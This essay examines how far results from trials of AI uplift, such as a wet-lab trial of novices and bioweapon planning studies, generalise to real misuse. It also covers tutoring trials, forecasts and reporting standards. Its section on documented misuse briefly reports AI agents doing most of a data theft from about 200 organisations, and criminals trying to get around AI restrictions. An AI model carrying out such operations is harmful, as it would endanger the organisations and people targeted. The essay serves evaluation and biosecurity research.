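AI can have a tiny average effect on a group but a large effect on a few of its members. Suppose that without AI everyone's plan has a 2 percent chance of working. With AI, two people in 100 reach 50 percent and the rest stay at 2 percent. The average rises to just under 3 percent, a change that would not be statistically significant in most trials. As Paskov and colleagues point out, policy decisions often depend on rare or hostile behaviour rather than on averages.

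In the study by Gupta and colleagues, experts who did not know which participants had used a model scored each part of every plan and estimated the chance that the whole plan would succeed. The researchers compared the average scores of people with and without the model, and confirmed a material gain only for radiological weapons. For the other weapon types, a comparison of averages can't rule out that a few participants improved a great deal.

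Averaging each link separately hides even more. Suppose that one plan has a 90 percent chance of success at each of five links, and another has a 10 percent chance at each. The first has a 59 percent chance of completing the whole chain and the second has almost none, so the average is about 30 percent. Multiplying the average for each link, 50 percent, gives only about 3 percent (0.5⁵). Reports should therefore include the spread of results for complete plans and the share of people above a threshold set in advance. Luck may explain much of the best plan's score in a small group, so researchers could ask the top scorers to do another task before concluding that they are unusually capable.

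A trial in which nobody succeeds also leaves room for rare successes. Suppose that all 77 people in an AI arm fail. (In the Active Site trial, four of the 77 completed the core sequence.) If each person's true chance of success is *p*, the chance that all 77 fail is (1 − *p*)⁷⁷. The highest value of *p* that would still produce this result at least 5 percent of the time comes from:

(1 − *p*)⁷⁷ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/77) = 0.038

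The one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the success rate is 3.8 percent. At that rate, about 380 of 10,000 similar people would succeed. To lower the bound to 0.1 percent, researchers would need to test about 3,000 people and see no successes.

This bound applies only to people like the participants. If 1 percent of the population of interest has exceptional ability, a random sample of 77 has a 46 percent chance (0.99⁷⁷) of including none of them. Active Site's participants were volunteers rather than a random sample, and they averaged about 115 on a test of non-verbal reasoning with a population mean of 100, ahead of roughly five people in six. A participant who scored one standard deviation higher than another had about 1.9 times the odds of growing cells. The trial could not show whether higher scorers also gained more from AI, because the interval for that comparison ran from less than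 half the effect to more than twice the effect.

Some of the best-known biological attackers had far more training than the average novice. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an American military laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001. This is a good reason to study people with partial expertise, who may need help with only one or two of the steps.

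Novices still matter because there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million would attempt an attack. A country of 300 million people with 200,000 specialists would then have about 300 attackers, of whom an average of 0.2 would be specialists. If novices succeed 0.1 percent of the time and specialists 50 percent, the expected number of successes is 0.3 for novices and 0.1 for specialists. Doubling the novices' success rate to 0.2 percent would add more expected successes than the specialists produce in total, but no trial of a few hundred people could detect the change.

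### When one link can represent real use

A result on one link is a reasonable guide to real use if four conditions hold:

1. The link is a bottleneck, meaning that it stops people who could complete the rest of the chain.
2. People cannot avoid it by taking another route or by getting someone else to do it.
3. What counts as success in the trial is what the next link needs.
4. The conditions that change the effect of AI match those in the target, or differ in a way that moves the effect in a known direction.

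The number of people who fail at a link does not show whether it is a bottleneck in this sense. A link that stops 80 percent of people is not a bottleneck if nearly all of them would have failed at the next link anyway.

A hypothetical trial of appeals against parking fines meets all four conditions. A city council wants to know whether chatbots will help drivers get their fines cancelled. Researchers recruit people who have just received a fine, randomly assign half of them a chatbot, and give everyone the usual 28 days to write an appeal. Council officials who do not know who had the chatbot then judge each letter. Of the people without the chatbot, 30 percent write a letter that the officials would accept, compared with 45 percent of those with it.

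Writing the letter is a bottleneck because the only other step is sending it, which 95 percent of people in both arms do. The council accepts only written appeals, and the people who write them rarely pay a lawyer over a parking fine. Officials judged whether the letters were acceptable, which is what the next step requires. The participants are real drivers with their own money at stake, using their own phones. However, some drivers refused to take part because they did not want to risk working without a chatbot. In a survey, these drivers reported winning more appeals since they started using one. They probably gain more than the participants did, so the trial probably understates the effect. The council can expect chatbots to raise the share of successful appeals by at least about 14 percentage points (0.95 × 15), give or take the trial's margin of error.

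DNA assembly in the Active Site trial does not meet all the conditions if the target is a determined novice attempting a similar project. In the control arm, 62 of the 76 people failed at this task, but only four of those 62 went on to produce the virus with DNA that the researchers supplied, so most of them would have failed later anyway. The trial also prevented participants from getting help, while a novice outside it might persuade a more skilled person to do this part. The trial does meet the third condition, because success required an exact copy of the intended DNA, which is plausibly what a later step would need. It fails the fourth, because more time and better tools might increase the effect of AI while secrecy might reduce it, and nobody knows which would matter more. The trial's result on this task is therefore weak evidence about a real attempt, and would have been even if it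 had shown a large benefit instead of no clear one.

When an experiment fails a condition, researchers can sometimes fix this by changing the design, such as by letting participants recruit a helper or having them use their own product in the next task. Fear of arrest is harder to reproduce, so for dangerous projects researchers will usually have to address the fourth condition by arguing which way the missing fear biases the result.

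### What documented misuse can confirm

Records of real misuse describe people no researcher could recruit. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those involved included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money and politically motivated individuals. According to Hindustan Times' *Phishing, weapons and spying*, AI agents did nearly all the work in one theft of data from about 200 organisations, in roughly 34 hours. In several other cases, people mainly chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

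Such cases confirm that motivated people use AI for real attacks and that some of them give it several steps at once. They can also show when a trial's conditions are unrealistic. For example, a study in which people spend an afternoon asking a chatbot for advice is a poor model of an attacker who supervises agents for a day and a half. Researchers could list who was involved in each documented case, which steps they used AI for, what tools they had and how long they took, then compare the list with their own design.

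Anthropic judges uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but the cases do not measure it because they have no control arm. They cannot show whether the same attackers would have needed 40 hours or 400 without AI. According to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, the company also says that elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills. A successful attack by a skilled group using AI does not establish this, because the group might have succeeded without AI. Better evidence would be a person with no previous ability who completed an attack with AI, along with some record of what they had tried before they had it.

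Anthropic describes five biology cases, and both FOX Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* and LBC's *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks, conventional weapons development* report that they involved researchers or scientists whose work could have supported weapons development. These cases are a reason to study people with some expertise, but they don't show that novices get no help from AI. Novices may not have tried, may have used another company's model, or may have gone undetected.

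Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases and that they are not typical of misuse. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none involved its Fable or Mythos models, so the cases mostly show what people did with weaker models. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of AI in the cybercrime underground, warns that eye-catching cases may be only experiments with a new tool that never cause large-scale harm. It cites an analysis of 160 forum threads in which people mostly discussed getting around the restrictions on mainstream AI tools and had little success with products made for crime.

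Forum data give a broader view of ordinary criminals. Sundriyal and colleagues found that discussion of generative AI was concentrated in communities that share tools and techniques, and was nearly absent from those focused on committing fraud and extracting the money. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's account of agents that carry out most of an attack. But the forum data end in January 2026 and cover fraudsters who post in public, while Anthropic selected unusual operations, including some from later months. Capable groups may have adopted agents first. People may also talk least about the stages with the greatest legal risk, so a lack of discussion on a forum is weak evidence that nobody there uses AI.

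Neither kind of record shows how many attempts took place. Five detected cases imply about ten attempts if a company notices half of all attempts to misuse its models for biology, but about a hundred if it notices one in twenty.

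## Checking a result against other evidence

Records of misuse cannot show whether a trial's estimate of the size of AI's effect is accurate. The four other kinds of evidence below, in rough order of strength, are more useful for that.

| Check | What agreement would show | What disagreement would show |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the trial with other people, tasks or models | The effect does not depend on the first trial's particular mix | One of the changes matters, or one of the results was luck |
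| Varying conditions on purpose within one trial | The effect holds across the conditions tested | The condition that the researchers varied changes the effect |
| Comparing with field trials or staged releases | The trial's artificial conditions probably did not create the effect | Something about ordinary use matters, though often nobody can tell what |
| Comparing with forecasts made beforehand | Forecasters understood the trial | Forecasters misjudged the task or the AI, or the trial went wrong |

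The order depends on the quality of the studies, since a repeat with twenty people is weaker evidence than a field trial with thousands. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from a network of researchers who run experiments on politics and government, notes that extrapolating from an existing experiment can be as good as or better than running a second one in the new setting, if some strong assumptions hold.

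### Repeating the trial

Repeating an experiment with new participants tests whether the original result was due to chance. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences hold up with new data, and the effects in repeats are typically less than half as large as the original ones. One reason is that striking results are easier to publish, and some of them are striking by chance. If a single trial finds that AI tripled the success rate, a repeat will therefore probably find a smaller effect. This concern applies less to the Active Site trial, because its main result was near zero and so was not selected for being large.

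Reanalyzing the same data is no substitute for repeating the experiment, because whether a result passes reanalysis is almost unrelated to whether new data will agree with it. The guidelines cite evidence that 74 percent of reanalyses reach the original study's broad conclusion, but only 34 percent closely match its numbers.

Two trials can also produce different estimates when the true effect is the same in both. Suppose researchers repeat the spreadsheet trial with accountants and find a gain of 2 percentage points, compared with 10 for office workers. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 12 points. The difference is 8 points, with a margin of error of √(12² + 12²) = 17 points, so both groups may well benefit equally.

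If an effect survives a repeat that changes the people, tasks and models all at once, that is good evidence that the effect generalises, but if it disappears, nobody can tell which change was responsible. Active Site wants to extend its method to people such as doctoral students, to other practical skills and to other tools. If its next trial gave doctoral students the latest models and found a large effect, the cause could be the students' training or the models. The organisers would need a group of novices using the same models to separate the two.

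Having many trials does not help much if they all share a weakness. Ten trials that pay volunteers by the hour can all find the same effect, and that effect may still not hold for people who are paid only for results. Stanford's AI Hub for Education counted 52 causal papers on generative AI in education in November 2026, up from 20 in March. Only five of the new studies of tools for students took place in American schools, and the Hub warns in its review against generalising the findings broadly across those schools.

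### Varying conditions on purpose

Researchers can build some of this variety into a single trial. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee who practised maths on a computer. The software randomly assigned each pupil an AI tutor or no AI, one of two topics, and practice with or without a mastery rule, which required three correct answers in a row before moving on. About a week later, everyone took a short test on both topics.

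The rule alone produced no clear gain on the test. Among pupils who had to follow it, those with AI scored about three percentage points higher on a question type they had practised in the first exercise, but no higher on the matching question from a topic they had not practised. This makes it less likely that the AI group scored higher because its pupils were stronger. But the gain was only marginally significant, so the evidence that AI tutoring works better with such a rule is suggestive at best.

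The design is still a good model for trials of uplift. If the researchers had only compared teachers who liked the rule with teachers who didn't, any difference could have been due to the teachers themselves. EGAP considers this kind of evidence the strongest basis for generalising. Researchers establish how the effect changes with a condition that participants did not choose, then project the result onto the target population by a method such as reweighting. The projection can only cover conditions that varied in the experiment. All of these pupils were in one school district and did the exercise in the same spring, so the experiment cannot show how the effect changes between districts or years.

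### Generalising the size or only the sign

A researcher may want to generalise the size of an effect or only its sign, meaning whether AI helps or harms. An employer deciding whether a licence is worth its price needs the size. Generalising only the sign requires weaker assumptions, and may be enough for someone testing the theory that chatbots help beginners find a method.

To generalise the sign of an effect (whether AI helps or harms performance), researchers choose several conditions and must assume that the effect in the target lies between the smallest and largest true effects in those conditions. Under this assumption, if AI helps in every condition, it also helps in the target.

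The simplest test uses the one-sided p-value in each condition, which is the chance of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI did not help there. If every p-value is below 0.05, the sign of the effect generalises. This test is strict, because one small or unlucky group can make it fail. A more flexible version estimates the number of conditions in which AI helps. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest. With four conditions, they multiply the smallest by 4, the next by 3, and so on. If a result is lower than the one before it, they raise it to match.

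Suppose that the spreadsheet researchers run their trial with practised and new chatbot users, and with limits of an hour and a week:

| Condition | P-value | Multiplied by | Result | What the result tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised users, one week | 0.004 | 4 | 0.016 | AI helps in at least one condition |
| Practised users, one hour | 0.010 | 3 | 0.030 | AI helps in at least two |
| New users, one week | 0.020 | 2 | 0.040 | AI helps in at least three |
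| New users, one hour | 0.200 | 1 | 0.200 | AI helps in all four |

The researchers can conclude that AI helps in at least three of the four conditions. Whether that is enough depends on the target. The short-sellers in the earlier example are practised users with weeks to work, so they most resemble the condition with the clearest benefit. But they have better tools than anyone in the trial, and if those tools move the effect outside the range found across the four conditions, the test result does not apply to them.

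We can apply this test to the Active Site trial by treating its five tasks as the varied conditions. The smallest p-value is 0.059, for growing cells, and multiplying it by 5 gives 0.295. By this standard, which is cautious by design, the trial does not establish that AI helped with even one task, although the AI arm was ahead on four.

### Field trials and staged releases

A field trial measures AI's effect where people would use it anyway. A company with 40 offices could release a new tool to ten of them each month, in random order. In the first month, it would compare the ten offices that have the tool with the thirty that don't have it yet.

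Before comparing a field result with a trial, researchers have to account for the difference between having access to a tool and using it. If almost everyone in a laboratory trial used the tool and the average gain was 10 percentage points, but only 40 percent of office staff with access use it, an average gain of about 4 points across all those staff would agree with the trial.

An experimental result and other evidence can show a real disagreement because people respond to one another. EGAP warns that strategic behaviour can invalidate an extrapolation from a local experiment. For example, a chatbot that improves one applicant's covering letter may help her get an interview. If every applicant uses the chatbot, all the letters improve, but the number of interviews stays the same if the employer still interviews five people.

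A staged release can be a very informative check for ordinary uses such as teaching, but it is a poor one for deliberate misuse. Attackers do not report their results, serious attacks are rare, and a company could hardly remove a model's safeguards for a random half of the public.

### Two AI tutors with opposite results

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026), published in November, describes two studies led by Jing Liu of the University of Maryland. One followed 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona whose schools had introduced Goblins, a maths website with an AI tutor. The other was a randomised trial at Liu's university, which wanted evidence before giving an AI assistant to all 40,000 of its students. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) gives the full results of the university trial.

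| | Goblins | University tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 6,000 pupils in one district | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Use | Help with maths problems that teachers assigned | Questions about course materials, whenever students liked |
| Comparison | Regular users with similar pupils who used it less or not at all | Classes of instructors randomly given the tutor with classes of other instructors |
| Period | One school year | One semester |
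| Outcome | Standardised maths test | Final course grades |
| Result, in standard deviations (SD) | 0.11 higher | 0.37 lower between classes in the same course |

A fall of 0.37 SD would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, the estimated fall was 0.29 SD, which was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Students in classes with the tutor also participated much less (0.90 SD) in online activities such as discussions and quizzes.

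The Goblins result cannot show that the tutor raised anyone's score, because regular users may have been keener on maths to begin with. If their extra motivation alone had raised their scores by 0.2 SD, the tutor would have lowered them by 0.09 SD. Barshay also makes this general point and says that the study's sponsor hopes to commission a randomised trial.

The university trial supports a causal conclusion, but its estimate is less precise than if the 2,379 students had been randomly assigned individually. The researchers assigned the tutor to instructors, there were only 30 of them, and students in the same class share a teacher and a marking style. If differences between instructors account for 5 percent of the variation in grades, a trial with this design and size is about as informative as one that randomly assigned 480 individual students. Instructors also knew that their classes had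 the tutor, because they chose which course materials it could draw on, and this may have affected how they taught or marked.

The two studies differ in many ways besides age, so they can't show that AI tutors suit children better than undergraduates. There is also evidence against that conclusion. In a randomised experiment with 334 university students, Fischer, Rau and Rilke found that access to an AI tutor raised test scores by 0.23 SD (*AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*). Students who could use the tutor throughout did better than those who first had to read on their own.

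A difference in length could explain why the two university experiments disagree. Students in the smaller experiment studied in a single short session, with no lectures or class discussions to skip. Over a semester, students could use the tutor in place of other ways of learning. Liu and colleagues found that about 74 percent of requests sought information, explanations or solutions, while 0.7 percent asked for feedback on the student's own work. This is consistent with that explanation, but the researchers acknowledge that such categories do not directly show whether students let the tutor do their thinking.

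The 0.48 SD gap between the two main results does not measure one tutor's advantage over the other, because one result is a correlation and the other is a causal effect, and they come from different kinds of test. The studies also do not show that assigning problems, as the Arizona teachers did, would have improved the university tutor's results. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign that feature among the university's own classes.

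The trial is unusually good evidence for the university's own decision because its students, instructors and software are nearly the same as those the decision concerns. It gives the university a strong reason not to release the same assistant unchanged. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so a version with a newer model or different instructions would need its own test.

### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

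Forecasts are the weakest of the four checks, but they are easy to collect and they record what experts believed before the results could influence their account. Before the Active Site results came out, 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete the three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last two columns of the table are derived from those medians.

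| | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points | 1.3 |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

The overall forecast for people without AI may not have been badly wrong. If their true success rate was 12 percent, the chance of five or fewer successes among the 76 people was about 9 percent. The forecast for people with AI was much further off. If their true success rate was 27 percent, the chance of four or fewer successes among the 77 people was less than one in a million.

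Virologists' forecasts of the success rates were the least accurate, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Yet they expected AI to add relatively little, and their implied risk ratio of 1.3 was the closest to the observed one. They seem to have overestimated novices more than they overestimated AI. This reading is tentative because there were only 17 virologists and the differences between groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

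Like the planners' expectations, these forecasts are inconsistent with the trial's result when stated in percentage points, but not when stated as ratios. Even the superforecasters' forecast of 8 points lies just outside the trial's confidence interval for the difference, while the trial's interval for the risk ratio includes every ratio in the table. So the experts were clearly wrong about how many novices would finish with mid-2025 models, but they may have been right that AI multiplies a small chance of success.

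The mismatch between the forecasts and the results neither validates nor discredits the trial, because the forecasters were predicting what the trial would find. Someone who correctly guessed that its tasks would be too hard for most novices would have scored well without knowing anything about AI use outside the trial. Even if the forecasts had matched the results, the experts and the organisers could have shared a mistaken picture of real projects.

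The forecasters also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause a trillion dollars of damage. After they learned the trial's results, their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. When they imagined a repeat in which 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, the median rose to 0.7 percent. These changes reflect how strongly the forecasters think such a trial indicates real danger, a judgement about external validity that no trial result so far can confirm.

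The forecasters' estimates also moved closer together after the results, but by then they had seen one another's predictions, so some of the agreement may be imitation. Repeating the trial would be a better test. For people with AI, the forecasters' median prediction was 7 percent in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in a 2030 repeat. Those predictions look low if better advice from newer models leads to finished work, but we don't yet know whether it does.

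METR describes predictions registered in advance as a very useful reference point. They are most useful when forecasters estimate the baseline rate and the effect of AI separately and give their reasons. If a forecaster expects novices to fail at choosing materials, for example, researchers can check that prediction regardless of the final success rate.

### Reporting advice on external validity

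Readers can make these comparisons only if reports describe the trial well enough. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for developers that test their models for dangerous chemical and biological abilities. The standard covers the quality of the report, not of the test. *Principles and Guidelines* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for designing, running and reporting randomised trials of people using AI.

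STREAM approaches external validity by asking developers to explain which threat a test is relevant to and which results would rule a worrying ability in or out. Developers should also name the exact model version, the safeguards and the elicitation methods. STREAM also asks them what evidence would overturn their conclusions, whether they registered this beforehand, and how well they expect models to perform in the near future.

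*Principles and Guidelines* is stronger on people and settings. It recommends that researchers define the target population separately from the sample, describe participants' expertise and AI literacy, and state where the findings should not be extrapolated. It also says that STREAM excludes randomised trials. STREAM's main checklist, which is for benchmarks, does exclude them, but McCaslin and colleagues include an appendix with preliminary advice on human uplift studies.

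A developer reporting a trial would do well to use both STREAM and the 33 guidelines, following STREAM to describe the threat and what would change the developer's mind, and the guidelines to describe the people and limits. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research. Neither STREAM's summary checklist nor the guidelines explicitly cover which way a result is likely to err, although readers making a decision often need that most.

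### Correcting an overbroad conclusion

A reader of the Active Site trial might conclude that "AI does not help beginners do biology." Almost every word needs correcting.

The claim that "AI does not help beginners with biology" is broader than the result supports. The study tested chatbots from mid-2025, and newer models give better advice on at least one of the tasks. Its result was uncertain, which is different from a finding of no effect. Hong and colleagues report that the participants came from the Boston area and that half of them studied a biological science, so they were new to laboratory work but not necessarily to biology. They attempted three particular tasks in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped.

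The sentence also leaves out the time limit and the comparison. Four people in the control arm admitted to occasional use of AI, but excluding them did not change any conclusion, so it is fair to describe the comparison as the internet alone. A bounded version would read:

A trial tested whether access to mid-2025 chatbots from three companies helped people complete three core molecular biology tasks within eight weeks, compared with the internet alone. The 153 participants were adults in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Chatbot access changed the share who completed the three tasks by an estimated −1.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −9.9 to +6.9), but the trial could not rule out a doubling of the low success rate. The trial probably understates what current models would add, and its success rates are probably too high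 for people who would have to set up their own laboratory.

The evidence does not show whether estimates of AI's effect on determined people with years to work are too high or too low, so the claim does not include a direction for the error.

Even a short news report could say that chatbots from 2025 gave novices no clear advantage in an eight-week laboratory trial, and that the trial was too small to rule out a large advantage.
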